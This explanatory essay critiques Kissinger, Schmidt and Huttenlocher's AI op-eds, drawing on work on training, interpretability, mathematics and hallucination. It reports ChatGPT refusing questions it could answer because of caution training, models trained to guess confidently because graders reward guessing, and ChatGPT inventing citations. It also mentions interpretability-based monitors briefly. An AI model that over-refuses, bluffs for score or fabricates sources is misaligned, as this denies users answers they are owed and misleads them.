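# Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's Wall Street Journal op-eds on AI, 2021 and 2023

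## The two op-eds and their authors

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher published two opinion pieces on artificial intelligence in the Wall Street Journal. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* appeared on 1 November 2021. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* followed on 24 February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In both, they argue that AI is ending a period of about 300 years in which people treated human reason as their main way of learning about the world. In the later piece, they add that AI gives people answers without the reasons behind them, and that people will be inclined to obey it.

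Kissinger had been US national security adviser (1969–75) and secretary of state (1973–77). He was 98 when the first piece came out and still chaired his consulting firm, Kissinger Associates. Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and its successor, Alphabet, until 2017. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who had worked largely on AI and computer vision, was dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had also joined Amazon's board in 2016, a post missing from the Journal's author notes.

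Kissinger came to the subject as a critic of Google. In TIME's interview *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021), he recalled thinking it extremely dangerous for one company to supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted. Schmidt persuaded him to attend a lecture on AI at the Bilderberg conference, an annual private meeting of European and American elites. TIME dates the lecture to 2016, but in June 2018 Kissinger himself placed it "three years ago", before the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, which fits 2015 better. Small seminars followed every three or four weeks. Huttenlocher joined to help turn the discussions into a text, and the three then met every Sunday afternoon for a year.

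*How the Enlightenment Ends* opens with that account of the lecture. Kissinger wrote the essay alone for The Atlantic, and in it he first warned that AI might outpace people's ability to explain the world. The three first published together in August 2019, also in The Atlantic. Their essay, *The Metamorphosis*, is a set of questions about strategy, companionship and truth. The first op-ed must have served partly to announce their book, *The Age of AI*, which went on sale the next day, 2 November 2021. Kissinger died in November 2023, aged 100. *Genesis*, which he wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year later.

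The three seem to have written only two Wall Street Journal pieces on AI. Kissinger's other articles for the paper in 2020 and 2021 are about the pandemic, nuclear weapons and the late George Shultz. The trio's other press piece of November 2021, *Machines Don't Blink*, was a book excerpt in Newsweek.

### What they mean by the Enlightenment

The Enlightenment was a European movement of the 17th and 18th centuries that made reason and testable inquiry the main source of authority about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its philosophers had great confidence in the human intellect and were suspicious of other authorities, such as tradition, superstition and miracles. In *The Metamorphosis*, Kissinger and his co-authors describe medieval people who saw the universe as an expression of divine will, then the break-up of the Church's unity, and then philosophers who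 replaced revelation with reason and experiment.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher are loose with dates. In the 2021 op-ed, the "Age of Reason" covers the 300 years up to the present, but its guiding maxim is "I think, therefore I am", which René Descartes published in 1637. This is a minor problem. A more important one is that they draw on two Enlightenment ideas without separating them. The first is a method by which a claim becomes credible through steps that other people can check. They have this in mind when they write in the 2023 op-ed that Enlightenment knowledge came "step by step, with each step testable and teachable". The second is independence of thought. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without guidance from another, and blamed laziness and cowardice for most of it.

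AI could damage method without damaging the public's independence, or the reverse. Method suffers when nobody can retrace how a machine reached its correct answers, however sceptical its users are. A public that stops checking answers has given up its independence, even if every answer comes with a complete proof. *Genesis* returns to this second worry and, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, warns of "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

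### The 2021 op-ed

The starting point is *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, published in October 2021 by Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They called for new rights against data-driven technology, citing facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests and health algorithms that underestimated kidney disease in African Americans. The rights they suggested included knowing when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights and having recourse when an algorithm does harm.

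Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher call such concerns "well-known and well-founded" and move on within a paragraph. The more fundamental change, they write, is that AI "will challenge the primacy of human reason". They argue that people have explained the world by investigating it since the Enlightenment, and that AI now investigates it too, faster and differently, and sometimes in ways people do not understand. Their examples are the chess program AlphaZero, the antibiotic halicin and the language model GPT-3. They conclude that people who use AI for one purpose may also unintentionally uncover aspects of reality that nobody could perceive before.

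That conclusion is narrower than the thesis. Telescopes and microscopes also showed people things they could not perceive unaided, and this strengthened human reason. To support the thesis, the authors must also claim that AI does some of the reasoning itself and that people cannot follow it. They assert this in the 2021 op-ed but argue for it at length only in the 2023 one.

Most of the rest is questions about the role left to humans. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask whether an AI that writes the year's best screenplay should win the Oscar, what happens to a child's friendships if the child comes to treat an AI assistant as a friend, whether a family may visit a nursing-home resident less often because a machine keeps her company, and whether a commander should heed an AI's recommendation that would cause casualties. They find these questions pressing because Google, Twitter and Facebook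 already use AI to filter more information than any person could, so AI is making decisions about what is important and "increasingly, about what is true". Schmidt answered "I did, I am guilty" when TIME suggested to him that Google's speed had helped cause the problem.

The op-ed ends by proposing a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. The authors say people should shape AI with human values, "including the dignity and moral agency of humans", with help from philosophers, doctors, historians and others outside the industry, and that a national commission should take up the work. They write that AI's advance is inevitable but its destination is not. Huttenlocher repeated this almost word for word to Adam Zewe (2022) of the MIT News Office five months later.

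### How ChatGPT was made

The second op-ed, from 2023, is about a different system, ChatGPT, and its argument depends on how engineers built that system. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple connected units, with a number, called a weight, on each connection. Engineers train the model to predict the next piece of text, without entering grammar or facts by hand, and it can then write and answer questions.

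In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If the network gave that word a one-in-two chance, the penalty is about 0.7; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which for current models takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Grammar, style and many facts help with prediction, so the network comes to represent them. To write, the network produces a next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

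No person chose any of those weights, which is why the authors complain that the "precise sources and reasons" for what the model has learned remain unknown.

A network trained this way continues text, which is a different thing from following instructions. Given a question, it may carry on with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out OpenAI's remedy, for which the company hired about 40 contractors:

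1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, over about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings a separate "reward model" learned to score an answer by how much a contractor would like it.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's score.

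Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, the tuned models made up material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

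OpenAI (2022) reported in its launch post that it trained ChatGPT with the same method, using conversations instead of single requests. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both user and assistant, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

The reward in this process measures what people prefer to read, so truth affects it only as far as the rankers notice it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it conceded that this stage of training had "no source of truth". It added that training for caution made the model refuse questions it could answer correctly, and that training a model to imitate human answers misleads it when the human has information the model lacks. Because this partial diagnosis was already public, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher overstate the mystery when they write, three months later,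 that the triggers of ChatGPT's false statements "remain to be discovered".

Their description of the training is otherwise fair, and they correctly expected that developers would soon let the model take in new information. ChatGPT can now search the web. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to the training (described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). It is meant for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where correctness matters and a computer can often check the answer, so training now has a source of truth for at least those tasks. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

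### The 2023 op-ed

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher begin the 2023 op-ed with Gutenberg. Printing, they write, spread human thought quickly and widely, let scholars replicate one another's findings, and so "generated the scientific method". Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content from patterns in its training data, works in the opposite direction by distilling a vast stock of existing writing. Readers of printed science could follow each step to a result, whereas ChatGPT users get the result first. The comparison compresses the history, since more than two centuries separate the Gutenberg Bible from the height of the Enlightenment.

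The main claim of the piece, which follows from this, is that AI opens a gap between knowledge and understanding. The authors use "knowledge" to mean having a correct result and "understanding" to mean being able to explain why it is correct. They say highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", and does so "inherently". Alongside their warnings, they allow that AI combined with human reason may be a more powerful means of discovery than reason alone.

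Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher then ask ChatGPT whether it can predict the future (it answers no) and have it write about arms control in Kissinger's manner. When they request references to his work, it invents most of them. They worry that prose this good will produce overconfidence, an instance of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. The answers also lack citations, so readers have little to check them against.

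Even if models became "fully interpretable and accurate", the authors write, students would still cheat, advertisers would still deceive, and people who leave their thinking to machines may lose the ability to write and judge for themselves. Here the worry about independence no longer depends on the worry about method, and would remain even if the problem of method were solved.

They argue that people must learn to question AI methodically, and that this takes practice. "Can we learn, quickly enough, to challenge rather than obey?" they ask. As an example, they ask at what point doctors will no longer feel comfortable questioning the software that reads their scans.

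Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher put the cost of training each of the biggest models in 2023 at more than $1 billion. That looks high, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives hundreds of millions of dollars for developing a leading system three years later. Because of this cost, the three men expect a few companies and a few superpowers to control the best machines, at least until older models become cheap and spread. They also foresee a revival of "mystic religiosity" around an authority whose reasoning people cannot inspect, and they call for stronger cultural norms, changes in education and new moral leadership.

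The weakest passage is about physics, and the rest of the piece does not depend on it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher take from quantum theory the idea that observation creates reality, and suggest that machines may therefore change "the fabric of reality itself" because they observe faster than people do. This treats one contested reading of quantum mechanics as settled. Even if that reading were correct, a language model does not carry out a quantum measurement when it processes text.

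### From questions to warnings

The main example changed from specialised systems in the 2021 op-ed to a public chatbot in the 2023 one. In 2021, chess grandmasters and laboratory scientists were the people faced with something they could not explain. The 2021 op-ed also listed GPT-3, but few readers would have tried it. In *AI Is Not Our Destiny. You Are*, Jason Furman (2026) told Harvard's graduating class that they probably had no idea GPT-3 existed when they arrived in August 2022. ChatGPT gained more than a million users within days of its release, and after that anyone with a browser could get an answer they could not explain. This partly explains why so much of the 2023 op-ed is about obedience, which was hardly a theme in 2021.

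The tone changed as well. The 2021 op-ed has fourteen questions in about 800 words. The 2023 op-ed is about five times as long but has only a few more questions, and the extra space goes to statements about what AI will do and what people must do about it. Its questions are also darker. The three had written in *The Metamorphosis* that AI is "neither malicious nor kind", but by 2023 they were asking what would happen if "an element of malice" emerged in it.

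ChatGPT only partly explains the alarm, because Kissinger had already warned about AI in 2018, before he wrote with the others. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend, and predicted that AI would make mistakes faster and of greater magnitude than people do. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review of the 2021 book *The Age of AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, reports finding no such sentiment in the book.

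## The claim that AI brings knowledge without understanding

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in their 2023 op-ed that knowledge and understanding had until then "moved in tandem". Their main argument was that AI systems "start at the other end" from Enlightenment science and deliver a result without the steps that lead to it. They concluded that people who rely on AI will collect more and more correct results that they cannot explain.

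That history is oversimplified, because results have often come long before explanations. In 1747, in the middle of the Enlightenment, the naval surgeon James Lind tested several remedies on sailors with scurvy and found that oranges and lemons worked. Nobody knew why until chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Scientists could accept such results because anyone could repeat the trial. It would be new if AI made unexplained results the norm, or if the explanations never came.

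### What exactly is missing

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher conflate three things a person might lack: an account of how the model works, a reason why its answer is true, and a way to check the answer. For example, if a machine outputs that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying. To see why it is true, it helps to know that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and a teacher could turn that into a method for other numbers. A person can check the answer and understand why it is true without knowing what happened inside the machine.

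In the 2023 op-ed, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher start from the fact that nobody knows how ChatGPT stores and retrieves what it has learned. They infer that its outputs are hard to explain, and then that the truth of those outputs will need "entirely different methods" of justification. Neither inference follows, though the second conclusion is reasonable for a chatbot's unsourced reply about history, which may be a hallucination. The problem in that case is that the user may have no knowledge at all.

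Philosophers would also object to the op-eds' use of "knowledge" for a result that is merely correct. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2024), Hila distinguishes trusting a reliable source from having reasons one can give, and argues that only the reasons produce knowledge. By that standard, a machine's correct answer becomes knowledge only when somebody can justify it. Hila also holds that language models only pass on information that people have already justified. That was a fair description in 2024, but AI has since produced proofs that no person had found.

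### AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. The 2021 op-ed says it "conceived of chess anew". Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had used the same example in The Atlantic in 2019, and Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* carried a reply from the computer analyst Jonathan Bartlett. He wrote that AlphaZero might have found a way of playing that works but that people cannot understand, or it might only have reached an unexplored area of chess.

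McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. Research on a different chess model gives the op-ed's claim more support. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the model's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50–65% accuracy from the deeper layers, which drive its best play.

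So a strong program may well contain chess ideas that people lack. Can people learn them? Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find out. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones from its search, and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers *z*, after each move. They represented a concept as a list of weights *v* that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every move *t*:

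*v* · *z*ₜ(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

Many lists satisfy this, so they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size. Most of its weights are zero, which keeps the concept narrow. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these fit grandmasters' games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

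Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They solved a first set unaided, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

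In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Although a world champion missed the idea, a club player can follow this explanation of it.

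The study was small and had no comparison group, and it counted an answer as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers allow that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves in general. They also admit that they cannot say precisely what unites the examples of a concept. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from the examples, but nobody can yet put it into words. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that complex AI "inherently" adds to knowledge and not to understanding, and it concerns the first example that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher themselves give.

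### Halicin

The antibiotic halicin is a better example for them, but they get the story wrong. In the 2021 op-ed, they write that MIT researchers had AI model "millions of compounds in days", and that the researchers called finding halicin without AI "prohibitively expensive", which the three writers take to mean impossible. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, found halicin in a library of 6,111 molecules, while conventional laboratory screens can handle hundreds of thousands. They searched 107 million molecules afterwards and found other compounds. The phrase "prohibitively expensive" comes from MIT News' *Artificial intelligence yields new antibiotic*, where Regina Barzilay, one of the senior researchers, applied it to exploring "large chemical spaces", not to halicin.

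Stokes and colleagues first tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop growth. They ran the network on the library and tested its 99 top-ranked new molecules in the laboratory. Fifty-one worked, compared with 2 of the 63 it had ranked lowest. Halicin ranked 89th, and the researchers chose it because it looked unlike known antibiotics, had low predicted toxicity and was already under study as a diabetes drug.

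The op-ed is right that the network's prediction didn't explain how halicin kills bacteria, since its training data recorded only whether they grew. The researchers then worked out the mechanism through ordinary laboratory experiments. They tried to breed resistant bacteria, whose mutations might have given a clue, but got none in 30 days. They then measured which genes became more or less active in *E. coli* exposed to halicin. The pattern suggested that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membrane and use as a source of energy.

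If that hypothesis was right, halicin would weaken in more alkaline surroundings, interfere with tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs the acidity difference to enter the cell, and help kanamycin, which relies on the membrane's voltage. Experiments confirmed all three predictions, and tests with a fluorescent dye that responds to the voltage also supported the hypothesis. In mice, halicin cut a drug-resistant wound infection to undetectable levels in five of six animals and cleared the gut bacterium *C. difficile* from all four treated animals within 96 hours.

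Each of those steps can be tested and taught, and the scientists took them after the AI had finished. The explanation is still incomplete. A later paper, *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*, did report resistant bacteria, with mutations affecting protein production, transport and the chemical processing of nitro groups. It also reported that rats clear halicin from the blood too quickly for it to treat infections throughout the body. Nobody has explained in published work why the network ranked halicin where it did, but a doctor would not need to know that to use the drug.

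### GPT-3 and the Turing test

The third example was false when the op-ed appeared in 2021. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher say that GPT-3's writing meets the standard Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tested GPT-3's successor, GPT-3.5, in online chats of up to five minutes with one partner at a time. Interrogators took GPT-3.5 for human in 5% to 20% of games, depending on its instructions. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for human in 22% of games, the best version of GPT-4 in 49.7%, and real people in 66%. Some of the GPT-3.5 figures come from only 21 games, but the older GPT-3 is unlikely to have done much better.

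The claim later came true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-way format with 284 participants and 1,023 games. When they told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. Without that persona, interrogators picked it 36% of the time, and they picked ELIZA 23% of the time.

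It is not clear how passing a Turing test bears on the claim that AI brings knowledge without understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, and many judged by writing style or gut feeling. A machine can pass by imitating a person for five minutes, without discovering anything that people then fail to explain.

### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence both for and against the claim now comes from mathematics, where AI has begun to settle major open problems, often with machine-checked proofs. The prover writes such a proof in the formal language of a program like Lean. A small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier lines. Someone who trusts the kernel, and has confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, can be sure of the result without reading the proof.

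Such a proof is more thoroughly tested than anything Enlightenment mathematicians produced. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher thought the truth of generative AI "may never become similarly absolute", but it already has for theorems.

A proof checker treats every line alike, so its approval does not show which step contains the new idea, which thousand are bookkeeping, or whether the method would work on the next problem. Mathematicians met this difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with a proof checker in 2005, which ended any doubt about errors but did not explain why four colours are enough. The op-ed lists "testable" and "teachable" side by side as if they came together, but a machine-checked proof can be testable without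 being teachable.

Two results from autumn 2026 show how people can catch up with AI. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, and computer scientists had built many other results on it. OpenAI's AI refuted it on 26 October with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof generally requires finding out which parts of it matter. The researchers may have had help from AI, but their proofs are still easier for people to learn.

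In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. As Scott Aaronson (November 2026) relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Knowledge came before understanding, as the op-ed predicts, but understanding did follow.

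Leading mathematicians nevertheless share a concern close to the op-ed's. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding, as the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports. Normally mathematicians discuss and simplify a solution until graduate students, and eventually undergraduates, can learn it. The medallists complain that some AI solutions are released so hurriedly that nobody has drawn out the new ideas. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, one of the 25, also said that human understanding is the goal of mathematical research when he endorsed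 the Leiden Declaration, a separate statement by mathematicians.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have already changed their rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must now include a video of an author explaining it, and nobody may submit more than five. Even so, the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number.

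This is good evidence for the op-ed's worry but poor evidence for its theory, because neither the medallists nor the committee claim that people *cannot* understand what AI finds. Their complaint is about time and incentives. Experts rushed to simplify the refutation of a famous hypothesis, but probably no one will do the same for most of those 1,665 papers.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. Humans produced the classification of finite simple groups, yet it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise "take a village" to interpret what an AI produces. Nguyen is right that people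 shared the work of understanding long before AI, but the classification took decades, which gave mathematicians time to read it as it developed.

### Can engineers explain ChatGPT?

Gizmodo mocked the authors for presenting ChatGPT as mysterious. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT transcends human knowledge*, engineers "can and have explained" the system as a large language model that uses vast amounts of online data to interpret a prompt and predict possible answers.

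That explains how engineers produced the model, not how the finished model arrives at an answer. They know the training rule because they wrote it. It adjusts the weights to make the next word less surprising, but knowing the rule does not tell them what billions of adjusted weights do. A biologist can likewise understand natural selection without knowing how a kidney works. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, makes a related point about scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. They describe the improvement without explaining why it brings new abilities. Levin's explanation, based on the geometry of the spaces in which models represent meanings, is much more speculative, but the reply to Gizmodo does not depend on it.

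Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work, and they have made progress but are far from a full account. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was moving away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks. That goal has proved difficult, and the team now wants safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

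Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's view has therefore held up better than Gizmodo's. They wrote that the mystery of machine learning would last "for the indefinite future", and almost four years later one of the leading teams has put off trying to dispel it completely. But they did not see how little the mystery matters for some kinds of answer. The people who simplified the 3-SAT proof could work from the proof without knowing what had happened inside OpenAI's model.

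### Quantum measurement and "the fabric of reality"

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher stretch the argument furthest when they turn to physics. They start from the premise that before a measurement "nothing can be said to exist", and suggest that fast machine observers could therefore speed up reality.

Quantum theory gives a system a state before anyone measures it. For example, measuring an electron's spin along a chosen axis always gives either "up" or "down". Physicists write the electron's spin state before the measurement as *a*|up⟩ + *b*|down⟩, where |*a*|² is the chance of finding "up" and |*b*|² is the chance of finding "down". The electron exists throughout, but it may not have a definite spin along that axis before the measurement. The measurement is a physical interaction that correlates the electron's state with that of an apparatus and leaves a record. Afterwards, physicists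 describe the electron by the state that matches the result.

Interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about what happens between measurements. On some interpretations, the measurement brings the definite value into being. In Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions all along, and in the many-worlds interpretation every outcome occurs. None of these interpretations depends on the speed or intelligence of whoever examines the record. Long before modern AI, electronic detectors registered particles far faster than a person could, and the software that analyses their data runs after the measurement is over. Air molecules and light also interact constantly with everyday objects, with much the same effect as a measurement, so an extra observer changes nothing about a table.

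Faster observation also wouldn't speed anything up in the way Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher suggest. Physicists can hold certain quantum systems almost still by measuring them often enough, which is known as the quantum Zeno effect. The three also write that dependence on machines will alter reality. That is plausible as a claim about what people come to believe, but it doesn't depend on quantum theory.

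## The claim that people will trust machines too much, and the call to check them

In their 2023 Wall Street Journal op-ed, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write that ChatGPT seems to a naive user like an extremely fast librarian and scholar with a professor's command of every subject. It replies in seconds and in good prose, but it gives no sources and has no author whose leanings a reader could judge. They expect this to make people trust its answers too much and miss its errors.

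Later in the piece, they also worry that people will lose skills, and that future leaders may find it harder to distinguish what they intuit from what they have absorbed mechanically. They don't quite connect these points, but the problems reinforce each other. People who trust machines let errors through, relying on machines weakens the skills needed to catch those errors, and people with weaker skills have more reason to trust the machines. As a remedy, they want people to learn to interrogate a model's answers, "even when we do not know the answers ahead of time".

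### The six references

In one small test, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for "six references on Henry Kissinger's thoughts on technology" and got a list of articles supposedly by him, all with plausible topics and outlets. One title was real but had the wrong date, and ChatGPT had made up the other five. They guessed that the titles might exist as isolated sentences in its training data.

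One prompt is little evidence of how often this happens, but larger tests have found the same problem. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 citations and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Linardon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental disorders. It invented 35 of its 176 citations, or 20%, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. It invented 6% of the citations on depression, which has an enormous literature, and 28–29% of those on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a chatbot that searches the web can copy a real reference instead of composing one.

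Only Kissinger could spot the invented titles at a glance, because he knew what he had written. Anyone else could have found them in a few minutes with a library catalogue, which makes an invented title one of the easiest falsehoods to check. ChatGPT also gave the authors balanced, seemingly thoughtful answers about Russia's role in European stability, and readers couldn't use a catalogue to check whether those were right.

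### Why language models make things up

The op-ed wrongly treats "hallucination" and "stochastic parroting" as two names for the same thing. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. That describes how a model produces all its text, true or false, whereas a hallucination is a false statement. A model that parrots "Paris is the capital of France" is correct. The confusion is understandable, because some researchers blame hallucination on the randomness of language models, a view that *HIDE and Seek* (2025) links to the parrot label. But even on that view, parroting would be the cause of hallucination, not another word for it.

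The op-ed said that the triggers of these errors had yet to be discovered. Two and a half years later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with one part for each stage of training.

The first part concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and his co-authors compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and invalid statements. They use the model itself as the sorter, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

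error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − *δ*

where *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is normally small after pre-training.

If someone never appears in the training text, the model can't tell their birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so it gives each date the same probability. When it sorts right dates from wrong ones, it gets half the mixture wrong. With *δ* at zero, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model writes a date. This is consistent with picking a date at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

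For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory also gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is a standard statistical guide to how many are missing. The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains plenty. It also fits what Linardon and colleagues found, since papers on body dysmorphic disorder appear less often than papers on depression.

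Hallucination is still not inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach models to hold back because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and a blank earns nothing, so a developer who wants high scores ends up with a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than a blank only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

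This is a good answer to the op-ed's question about obscure facts, including the titles of Kissinger's articles. But it is a statistical answer that predicts some of a model's statements will be false, and roughly which kinds, so a reader still has to check whether a particular statement is false.

### How often they guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. Its researchers ask a model difficult factual questions and set aside the ones it gets right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, at 59%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis'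 *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

Suppose each model fails to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra would then give about 24 wrong answers (59% of 40), and Argon about 2. So with a rate of 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer about 24% of all the questions wrongly, not 59%.

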